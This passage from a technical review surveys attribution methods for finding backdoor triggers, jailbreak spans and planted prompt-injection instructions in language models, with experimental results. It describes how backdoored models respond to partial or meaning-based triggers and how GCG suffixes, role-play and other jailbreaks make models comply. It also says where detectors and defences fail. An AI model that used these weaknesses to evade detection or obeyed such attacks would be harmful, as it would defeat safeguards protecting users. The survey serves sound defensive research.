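| ALBERT | 0.4% | 20.1% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa | 1.3% | 26.9% | 88.5% |
| DeBERTa | 13.9% | 48.5% | 92.7% |

The method works almost perfectly on BERT and much less well on DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. ALBERT, which reuses a single attention block in every layer, had lower anomaly scores that were closer together, so Das and colleagues used a different threshold for it, the 65th percentile. At that threshold, the method alters about 35% of clean texts. In one test, ALBERT's clean accuracy was 81.5% with this method and above 90% with each of the five other defences.

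These numbers measure how well X-GRAAD disarms a trigger. Das and colleagues report no precision or recall for the words it picks out, but they show that, on one dataset, the trigger words had far higher average scores than other words. Most of their triggers were rare two-letter strings, which have no other role in a sentence. No one had trained these classifiers to give misleading attributions, as a determined attacker might.

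### Recovering a trigger from one mistake

A company that provides a general-purpose model may learn of a backdoor only when a customer complains. Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, consider customers who use such a model to turn each input into a vector and then train their own classifiers on the vectors. The provider cannot see a customer's classifier, so it cannot attribute the wrong label directly. Instead, the customer sends two inputs that belong to the same class, one that the classifier got wrong (x_b) and one that it got right (x_r). The provider computes the distance between their vectors:

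D = 1 − cos( h(x_b), h(x_r) )

Here h(x) is the vector for input *x*, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The provider covers one part of the misclassified input at a time and records how far D falls. This is a leave-one-out score that uses a distance instead of a probability. A clustering algorithm then divides the words or pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the high-scoring group is the estimated trigger.

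Clustering removes the need to choose a threshold, but it always produces a high-scoring group. When Liu and colleagues gave the procedure an image that the classifier had misclassified for ordinary reasons, it still returned a "trigger". The procedure can locate a trigger if there is one, but the provider needs other evidence that the model has a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues used the estimated trigger to repair the model, training it further until adding the trigger to clean inputs barely changed their vectors. In four tests on text, the attack success rate fell from 68–100% to 17–24%. The classifiers had only two labels and mislabelled about 20% of ordinary texts anyway, so little of the remaining rate was due to the trigger.

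On images, they also compared four attribution methods within the same procedure. The trigger was a white square in one corner. Ablation, which here meant covering parts of the image, recovered most of the square, as did Grad-CAM, a method that combines gradients with the activity of a late layer. After repair, the attack success rates were 2.4% and 3.4% respectively. Two purely gradient-based methods recovered only part of the square and left rates of 11.9% and 13.6%. Ablation did best in this comparison, but a solid square is easy to find by covering regions, and words in a sentence may behave differently.

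A single example may also not be enough to learn everything about the trigger, such as whether its position matters. In another image test, the attacker put the trigger in a random place each time, and attribution identified its pixels in one image. A repair that always inserted the recovered trigger in the same place left the attack with a 41% success rate, while one that inserted it in random places left 3.5%.

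### Triggers with several parts or no fixed wording

Li and colleagues state that AttDef works only against fixed, inserted triggers. Other triggers cause difficulties that follow from how the scores work.

Splitting a trigger into several words can dilute the score of each. In the made-up 20-token text, suppose two trigger words share the attention and gradient that one word had before. Each now scores (2.5 − 1) × 3 = 4.5 instead of 24. If five words share them, each receives exactly average attention and scores zero. Results from AttDef suggest that dilution occurs in practice. It reduced the attack success rate on tweets by 61 points when each contained one trigger word, but by only 24 points when each contained three. Li and colleagues doubt that dilution is the main reason for the poor results on tweets, since AttDef handled several trigger words in news articles and long reviews. They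 suspect that attribution scores are unreliable for rare tokens in informal writing.

A classifier may also avoid dilution by learning to rely mostly on one word of a phrase. Das and colleagues found this when they trained BERT with three different triggers of two or three words. Altering the highest-scoring tokens reduced the attack success rate from 83% or more to 6% or less in all three cases. Finding that one word was enough to disarm the backdoor, but an investigator who reported it as the trigger would have missed the rest of the phrase.

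Chat models can respond to an incomplete trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on several backdoored models. In a small version of Google's Gemma, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed more. If most of a trigger is enough to set off the behaviour, deleting one token at a time changes little, and every token gets a low leave-one-out score. This is the previous section's problem of interchangeable spans, except that here the spans are pieces of one trigger. Deleting longer runs of text avoids it.

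Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained four such backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. One makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another makes it adopt a romantic tone with users who disclose acute emotional distress.

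In the second case, the trigger is the user's own account of a problem. Attribution would probably give that account a high score, but this would not indicate a backdoor, because any sensible reply from a clean model would also depend on what the user wrote. A third backdoor activates only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The claim might stand out, since it should have little effect on a normal answer, but the policy question would score highly in any model. If the auditor had a clean version of the model, comparing its scores with those from the suspect model could separate the backdoor's effect from the input's normal influence on the answer.

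A trigger that consists of a writing style may have no high-scoring words. If every token in a text contributes equally to the style, each one receives average attention and has an average gradient. Each token's X-GRAAD score is then zero, however strongly the style as a whole affects the output. Scores for whole sentences have the same weakness when every sentence is in that style. In *MetaBackdoor*, an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor by growing long enough, without any added trigger text.

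### Signals that detect a trigger but do not control the behaviour

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the trigger there instead of in the input. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor. A fixed three-word sequence made the models continue an English prompt in French, and another sequence made them continue it in German.

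They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that describe a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Here *x* is an activation vector at some point in the model, *b* is a constant, hⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, and dⱼ is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic, a language or a trigger.

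Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger and inactive on other text. The other text included ordinary translation requests, because a feature that represents French in general would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. To test whether the selected features controlled the language switch, they set them to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched. They also added a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts and measured how often that caused a switch.

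The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. JumpReLU and Matryoshka are sparse autoencoder designs. "Enriched" means that about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger, compared with about 0.02% otherwise.

| Language | Autoencoder and training data | Best F1 as a detector | Clean prompts that switched when a feature was added | Fall in switching when features were set to zero |
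| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | JumpReLU, standard | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | JumpReLU, enriched | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka, enriched | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |
| German | JumpReLU, standard | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | Matryoshka, standard | 0.957 | 0% | 5 points |

The features detected the trigger well in every row, but their control over the switch ranged from almost complete to almost none. Features in the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks often responded reliably to the trigger, yet setting them to zero rarely stopped the switch. The features that controlled it were in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

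The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders, so they do not describe one feature. A failed intervention can also have more than one cause. For French, the two autoencoder designs gave different results on the same underlying model, which suggests that some failures reflect how an autoencoder divides up the activations. For German, Antoun and colleagues point to the small amount of German in the model's training data.

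The result is a reason not to treat a feature's activity at a suspicious word as an explanation of the output. The activity shows that the model's activations register the word, but an investigator still has to remove the word to learn whether the output depended on it. Earlier work on the same model found that its first few layers combine information about the three trigger words at the position of the last one, and later layers carry the signal from there. A score that follows attention from the response back to the input might therefore highlight the last word and miss the other two.

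Antoun and colleagues also knew the triggers from the start. They needed triggered prompts to select the features and the triggers themselves to enrich the training data. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have the prompts or the triggers.

### When nobody has seen the trigger

For a classifier, an auditor can try likely triggers one by one. Lyu and colleagues' detector, AttenTD, inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into clean texts and keeps those that flip nearly all the labels. It also combines the most promising words into phrases. If attention drifts towards a remaining candidate, the detector flags the model as backdoored. AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of models correctly on four datasets. But the word and phrase triggers in those models also came from a list of neutral words, so the search was likely to include them.

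Trying every possibility is hopeless for a chat model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and the auditor may not know what bad behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reduce the search by using the model's memory of its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and a backdoored model may memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

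1. **Extract training data.** The auditor gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces a varied collection of text, some of it close to the training examples.
2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and collects fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
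4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's responses to a larger set of prompts.

The score in the third step has three parts. Leaving out some scaling and correction terms, it is

L(c) = γ × attention from the prompt to *c* + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log P(ordinary answer | *c*, prompt)

averaged over the test prompts, where *c* is the candidate. The Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. The last part falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. It amounts to ablation in reverse, since the scanner adds a span and measures what happens to the probability of a response that the model wrote without it.

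The attention result contrasts with what Lyu and colleagues saw in BERT, where other words shifted their attention to the trigger. In the chat models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the prompt that followed attended to them very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. A rule that looks for tokens with unusually high attention from the rest of the input could therefore select tokens other than the trigger. The finding covers only attention within the input, so it does not show whether attention from the response would still reveal the trigger.

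The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It also detected more of the fixed-sentence models than two earlier scanners, one of which works only if the hidden behaviour is known in advance.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a sizeable error rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed outputs. In that test, one candidate, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it happened to make the model's answers to unrelated questions unusually alike.

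The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 models with a fixed output. In most of its other successes, it found part of the trigger or the trigger with extra text. Two of the strings it found for Llama-3.1-8B barely resembled the real trigger, yet set off the behaviour every time. A working substitute is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but it is less useful for searching old logs for the attacker's inputs, which would contain the original trigger.

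In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner selected a piece of the hostile sentence over the trigger. The models had memorised that sentence too, and feeding part of it back to them disturbed their internal signals as the trigger did.

The scanner needs no information about the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour the auditor is looking for. For fixed outputs, it checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions similar. For insecure code, it runs a program that detects known vulnerabilities and checks whether the candidate at least doubles their rate. The weights in the score also differed between the two tasks. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased would need a new test.

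The method also depends on memorisation. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger and the same response, which favours memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. In their models, only about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. The triggers were also kinds of meaning with no fixed wording, so even perfectly memorised examples might share no fragment for the second step to find.

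Their own method looks for unusual processing instead. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank them by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts related in meaning to the trigger also tend to produce large differences, so an auditor may get a clue to the trigger without guessing it first.

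They tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts and measured the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The backdoor that requires both a federal job and a policy question scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. When only the ten highest-ranked groups were measured, which an auditor would read first, these two backdoors scored 0.74 and 0.32. Results varied for backdoors triggered by a fixed string. One with the same trigger as the hostile-sentence models in the Microsoft tests scored 0.40 on the full ranking (0.17 at random), while two in which an exact suffix makes the model comply with harmful requests scored 0.80 and 0.85 (0.31 at random).

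The ranking applies to whole prompts. If one of them sets off the hidden behaviour, the auditor can then use attribution to score its parts. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. An auditor with a smaller or narrower collection might have no prompts near the trigger to rank.

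## Can attribution mark the part of a prompt that causes a jailbreak?

An investigator studying a jailbreak already has the text to score, because the attacker typed it into the prompt. But the prompt contains both a harmful request and whatever made the model comply. Instructions for credit card fraud depend heavily on the words that asked for them, so scoring the prompt by its effect on the full answer would mark the request along with the jailbreak. One way around this is to score the prompt by its effect on only the first words of a reply that agrees to help.

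### Scoring a fixed opening

A safety-trained model that refuses usually does so in its first few words, while a jailbroken one tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, built a defence on this difference. It has four steps:

1. Compute the affirmation loss, −log P(a | x), where *x* is the prompt and *a* is the fixed sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The model does not have to write this sentence, so the defence can run before the model answers.
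2. Calculate each token's influence, which is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding: Influence(t) = ‖∂ log P(a | x) / ∂eₜ‖₂.
3. Mark the quarter of the tokens with the most influence.
4. Multiply the embeddings of the marked tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, and let the model answer the altered prompt.

Shrinking a token's embedding instead of deleting the token keeps some of its meaning, which matters because the method also alters harmless prompts. The method requires one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass.

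Hu and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small models from 2023, with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. GCG appends a garbled suffix. AutoDAN searches automatically for natural-sounding text that works, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. The many-shot attack puts invented dialogues before the request, and AIM is a fixed role-play. To measure how the defence affected ordinary use, they had GPT-4 compare the protected model's replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the protected model's reply.

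The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. The last column comes from a control in which Hu and colleagues shrank randomly chosen tokens.

| Attack | No defence | Marked tokens × 0.3 | Marked tokens × 0.4 | Random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 87% | 14% | 46% | 49% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 51% | 72% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 50% | 55% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
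| AIM | 85% | 5% | 85% | 75% |
| Average | 73% | 14% | 46% | 55% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 77% | 70% | 75% | 74% |

With a factor of 0.3, the marked tokens clearly matter more to jailbreaks than random ones do. They also matter more to ordinary prompts, since shrinking them lowered the win rate by about seven points, compared with about three for random tokens. Llama-2 resisted most of the attacks even without the defence. The defence lowered the attacks' average success rate on Llama-2 from 11.5% to 1.8%, and shrinking random tokens instead lowered it to 3.0%, so the choice of tokens made little difference for this model.

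The two middle columns show why a low attack success rate should not be read as accurate localization. The method marks tokens before it shrinks them, so it marked the same tokens in both columns, yet the role-play attack succeeded 5% of the time with one factor and 85% with the other. The best factor also depends on the model. *Attention Slipping* (2025) used Token Highlighter for comparison on four models and chose 0.5 for all of them, a value that left Vicuna with an average attack success rate of 60% in the original tests.

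A few examples give more direct evidence about localization. In three prompts with a garbled suffix, every marked token was in the suffix. Hu and colleagues do not report precision or recall, and the fixed quota of marked tokens limits recall. For example, if a 20-token request has a 20-token suffix, the method marks ten tokens, so it can find at most half of the suffix.

Because of the quota, the method also marks a quarter of every prompt, whether or not it contains a jailbreak. In harmless questions and in harmful requests with no jailbreak, the marked tokens were mostly question words, "please" and punctuation. The marks therefore do not show whether a prompt is an attack. Hu and colleagues suggest using them to explain a refusal after it happens, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* presents the method as a way to inspect jailbreak prompts.

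Because a gradient's length has no sign, the method may also shrink words that make the model wary, which could help the attacker.

### Detectors that score the whole prompt

The Token Highlighter team had already developed Gradient Cuff, which uses gradients to detect jailbreaks but doesn't locate them within the prompt. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how it works. Gradient Cuff first samples several replies and flags the prompt if the model refuses more than half the time. Otherwise, it adds random noise to the token embeddings and estimates how sharply the share of compliant replies changes. A steep change suggests a jailbreak, because in Chen's comparison Vicuna kept answering harmless prompts under noise, but its compliance with GCG prompts dropped quickly as the noise increased.

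Gradient Cuff adds the same noise vector to every token, so its result describes the whole prompt. It also takes a lot of computation, with 50 queries per prompt in the tests by Hu and colleagues. They report the average success rate of attacks against it on Vicuna as 24.3% in the text but 40.8% in their full results, and the second figure matches the average of the six individual results. The role-play attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

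GradSafe, another detector from 2024, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and checks whether the resulting gradient resembles those of known harmful prompts. *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that internal gradient patterns for such a reply differ between safe and harmful prompts. These detectors also classify the prompt as a whole.

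### Deleting tokens and checking the rest

Erase-and-check takes a different route. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, delete tokens and ask a safety classifier whether what remains is harmful. The model under attack plays no part. To defend against suffixes, the procedure removes tokens from the end one at a time:

flag x₁…xₙ if C(x₁…xₙ₋ᵢ) = harmful for at least one *i* from 0 to *d*

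Here *C* is the classifier, *n* is the length of the prompt and *d* is the longest suffix that the procedure guards against.

Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a request that the classifier recognises as harmful. After 15 deletions, only the request remains, and the procedure flags the prompt. This holds for every suffix of up to *d* tokens, however the attacker found it, and no other method described here offers such a guarantee.

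The guarantee holds only if the classifier recognises the bare request as harmful, so the certified detection rate is the classifier's accuracy on harmful requests without a suffix. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for Llama 2 prompted to act as a classifier, and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT. They trained DistilBERT on requests from the same collection as the test requests, so its accuracy on other kinds of harmful request may be lower.

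The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and every deletion creates another chance of one. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a" after a few deletions. Kumar and colleagues added shortened safe prompts to DistilBERT's training data to reduce false alarms. With deletions of up to 20 tokens, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

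A weaker classifier can make the procedure unusable. Hu and colleagues used the protected models themselves as classifiers and deleted tokens from anywhere in the prompt. Vicuna's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 77% to 21%, and Llama-2's from 76% to 41%.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can put the extra text. For a 50-token prompt and deletions of up to 20 tokens, guarding against a suffix takes 21 checks. Guarding against one block inserted anywhere takes 811, and guarding against tokens scattered through the prompt takes about 10¹⁴.

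Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions that give up the guarantee. One checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts, and it detected more than 90% of GCG attacks when the sample was 30% of those prompts. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the classifier's score for "harmful", and it reached the same detection rate in nine steps. This second version applies attribution to the classifier. It deletes the tokens that keep the classifier from recognizing the harmful request, which may not be the tokens that caused the target model to comply.

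### How a suffix dominates the start of the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied what a suffix does inside the target model in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They created 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, optimising each for one harmful request and then testing it on 741. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call this success rate the suffix's universality.

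A chat model's input has a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, and most of the suffix's effect passes through them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the sequence at a time. The attacks consistently failed when they blocked attention to the marker tokens, but only occasionally failed when they blocked attention to the reply's opening words.

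They then repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place, so the model no longer needed the suffix to produce one. Blocking the path to the markers still defeated most suffixes more than 60% of the time. A suffix therefore does more than make the model say "Sure", the only effect that Token Highlighter scores.

The reverse intervention supported the same conclusion. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that made the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the marker tokens from each successful prompt to its failed counterpart made most of the failed attacks succeed.

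They measured the suffix's share of the information reaching the last marker token. Let cᵢ be the vector that token *i* contributes there through attention, and *Y* the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The dominance of a span *s* in a given layer is

D(s) = ( Σ over i in s of cᵢ ) · Y / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, and a span whose contribution opposes the total has a negative score. Each cᵢ combines the attention weight with a transformed version of the token's representation, so attention sinks with tiny value vectors get little credit.

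The dominance of GCG suffixes, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of other appended text, such as formatting instructions, random words and a handwritten jailbreak. The harmful request's contribution shrank, and in one example it almost disappeared. A model that refuses based on the request's content may therefore have little information about that content when it starts to reply.

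Suffixes with stronger dominance tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship persisted among prompts that the model refused, so it was not just a by-product of successful attacks. Suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues designed for greater dominance worked on 21% of requests on average, compared with 11% for ordinary suffixes.

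They then tried to weaken this mechanism without being told where the suffix was. They selected the 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the marker tokens that had the largest attention weights, and reduced those contributions to a tenth of their size. The table shows the effect on GCG attacks, win rates for ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

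| Model | Attack success | Win rate | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

This impairs ordinary use less than Token Highlighter did on Vicuna, though the models and prompts differ. It remains untested as a method of localization. Ben-Tov and colleagues knew where each suffix began when they computed its dominance, and did not try to find suffixes in unfamiliar prompts by searching for the highest-scoring span.

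### When the first word looks normal

Research on images has found a weakness in scoring the start of a reply. A vision-language model turns a picture into a sequence of embeddings, called image tokens, and processes them alongside the text. Attackers can make the model produce an output of their choice by changing the pixels so slightly that people barely notice.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, replaced short spans of image tokens with zeros and checked whether such an attack still worked. Zeroing most spans made no difference, but zeroing a few narrow ones sharply reduced the attack success rate. The attack could depend on a small part of the token sequence even when the pixel changes covered the whole image. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, gives each image token a gradient score and replaces the highest-scoring 5% with zeros.

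The cheapest score uses the gradient of the first output token's log-probability. It works well when the attack changes that token. But suppose the model would normally begin its answer with "The", and the attacker's chosen output also begins with "The". If zₖ is the model's final score for token *k*, π(k) is its probability, and τ is the token "The", the gradient with respect to image token *j* is

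∂ log π(τ) / ∂eⱼ = ∂z_τ / ∂eⱼ − Σₖ π(k) × ∂zₖ / ∂eⱼ

When π(τ) is close to 1, the gradient saturates and these two terms nearly cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small perturbations, the remaining gradient is close to the clean image's gradient. It reflects the model's ordinary tendency to start with "The" and contains very little information about the words the attacker wanted afterwards.

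Their remedy is to look at the hidden state *h*, the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts the first token. This vector may contain information about the rest of the answer that the first token's probability does not reveal. They score each image token by how strongly it affects the length of *h*:

sⱼ = ‖ ∂‖h‖₂ / ∂eⱼ ‖₂

They also prove that this score ranks image tokens in roughly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full output. The proof relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that the image affects later words mainly through *h*, although a transformer can also attend to the image directly when it writes them. It also assumes that the direction in *h* that matters most for the later words is roughly the direction of *h* itself.

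The hidden-state score helps but does not solve the problem. When the first words differed, the attack success rate was 0.9% with either score. When they matched, it was 30.9% with the first-token gradient and 24.6% with the hidden-state score. Two published jailbreaks that control how the reply begins succeeded 71.5% and 97.7% of the time without a defence. The first-token gradient reduced these rates to 13.1% and 31.5%, and the hidden-state score reduced them to 7.9% and 20.2%.

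In additional results from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy at recognising very small objects fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. These drops are larger than the virtually nil loss of ordinary performance that they describe.

Token Highlighter uses a whole sentence, so it doesn't depend only on the first token. But that sentence could open a reply to almost any harmless request, and its gradient may partly reflect how the model normally responds to questions. This could explain why the method marks question words and punctuation in harmless prompts.

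### Prompts with no suffix to find

In a fluent role-play, the same text may both ask for harmful information and make the request seem acceptable. Hu and colleagues give three examples of requests that TAP rewrote this way. In these, Token Highlighter marked words that assigned the model a role, set up a story, gave an innocent-sounding purpose or told the model how to begin its answer. These words plausibly explain why the model complied, but this is harder to verify than when the jailbreak is a suffix, because nobody has an independent record of which words belong to the jailbreak.

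The defence was also less effective against these prompts. With the factor of 0.3, PAIR still succeeded 27% of the time and TAP 38%, compared with at most 14% for the other four attacks. In the same tests, a perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack but none of the PAIR or TAP attacks. The attention pattern found by Ben-Tov and colleagues is unlikely to help with these prompts, since the handwritten jailbreak in their comparison was much less dominant than the GCG suffixes.

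A more basic problem with deletion is that it may remove the request itself. An investigator who removes a suffix still has the original request and can check whether the model refuses it. If removing a story also removes the request, a different answer shows only that the question has changed. For the same reason, the guarantee of erase-and-check does not apply when no sequence of deletions recovers a request that the classifier recognises. Erase-and-check did reduce PAIR's success rate to 5% and TAP's to 18% on Vicuna, but the classifier used for those results made the model nearly useless for ordinary instructions.

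If the role and the request are in separate sentences, the investigator can replace the role with a neutral one, keep the request and generate new replies. The signed score log P(agreement | x) − log P(refusal | x) could help to choose which sentences to test. Removing a sentence that encourages compliance should lower the score, and removing one that encourages refusal should raise it. The investigator should also test groups of sentences, in case some are interchangeable.

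In some prompts, the fictional scene can't be separated from the request. If a prompt asks for a thriller scene in which a character explains a fraud to a friend, the same words describe the scene and ask for the method. The investigator can instead rewrite the whole prompt as a plain request for the same information and see whether the model refuses. A refusal would show that the fictional framing made the difference, but it wouldn't identify which span caused the jailbreak.

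## Can attribution find the planted passage in a long document?

An instruction planted in a document is easier to separate from its surroundings than a role-play jailbreak, because the attacker usually did not write the rest of the document. The amount of text makes it hard to find. A search assistant may read tens of thousands of words before it answers, and the planted instruction may be only twenty words long.

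A group at Pennsylvania State University developed two methods for this task, TracLLM and AttnTrace, and tested both on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The contexts average 11,214 words. In each one, the researchers inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, repeated at five random positions. They cut the text into 100-word passages, about 112 per context, and counted a passage as malicious if it contained any part of an instruction. Each traceback method had to return five passages.

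### Searching in groups

Computing Shapley values for 112 passages from 20 random orders takes about 2,240 forward passes. TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, reduces this number by scoring groups of passages before single ones:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. For 112 passages, this gives eight groups of 14.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the response.
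3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and drop the others from the context.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until only five single passages remain.

With 112 passages, the search takes five rounds and never scores more than ten groups at once, so 20 orders need at most about 960 passes. Later passes also take less compute because the context shrinks after each round. In the MuSiQue test, TracLLM took 404 seconds per answer with a precision of 0.94, while ordinary Shapley values with 20 orders took 1,876 seconds with a precision of 0.95.

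TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of each group's contributions, because Shapley values divide the credit among interchangeable spans. With five copies of an instruction, each copy is added first in about a fifth of the orders and gets nearly all the credit in those, so averaging only the largest fifth restores most of its score. In one test with five planted documents, this change raised precision and recall from 0.78 to as much as 0.90.

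TracLLM runs the search separately with single-span scores, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, and gives each passage the highest of its three results, so a passage that one method misses can still rank highly if another gives it a high score.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. The response must appear either exactly when all the responsible passages are present or exactly when at least one of them is, and the method must return at least as many passages as are responsible. Real responses may not meet these conditions, since a model may give the same wrong answer for several reasons or only some of the time.

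### Why attention spreads thin

AttnTrace, by Wang and colleagues from the same group, starts from attention weights. Averaging these weights over all the tokens in a passage gave a precision of 0.77 on MuSiQue. Wang and colleagues identify two reasons why the precision was not higher.

One is that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops and other delimiters. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. The weights on the remaining tokens are mostly noise, and averaging over a hundred words buries the useful ones. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention:

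e(C, t) = (1/5) × Σ over the five most-attended tokens *i* in passage *t* of a(i)

Here *C* is the context, and a(i) is the attention that the response gives to token *i*, averaged over heads, layers and response tokens.

The other reason is competition. The weights in an attention head sum to one, so if several passages push the model towards the same answer, they have to share. Suppose *m* tokens in these passages have similar key vectors, which determine how well they match the response's query. If Δ is the largest gap between their matching scores before the softmax, the highest weight that any of them can receive is

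a_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) e^(−Δ))

When the tokens match equally well, Δ is zero and the limit is 1/m. One such token could receive all the attention in a head, but five could receive at most a fifth each. Wang and colleagues also saw this in practice when they replaced more and more honest documents with false ones that supported the same answer, keeping the length constant. The largest weight on any important token fell steadily.

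AttnTrace reduces the competition by sampling. It draws 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, computes the score above within each subset, and combines the results:

α(t) = (1/30) × Σ over subsets C_b that contain *t* of e(C_b, t)

Sampling the context leaves fewer copies of a planted passage to share the attention. If an idealised head splits all its attention among five equally strong copies, each gets 0.20 in the full context. In a 40% sample that contains a given copy, that copy's share averages about 0.46, because the sample usually includes only one or two of the others and sometimes none. Sampling also cut memory use from 74.8 to 39.9 gigabytes for a context of 30,000 tokens.

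### Results on MuSiQue

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with precision for a second model, Qwen-2-7B, in the last column.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer | Precision on Qwen-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.62 |
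| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.57 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Single-span | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.93 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.94 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.93 |

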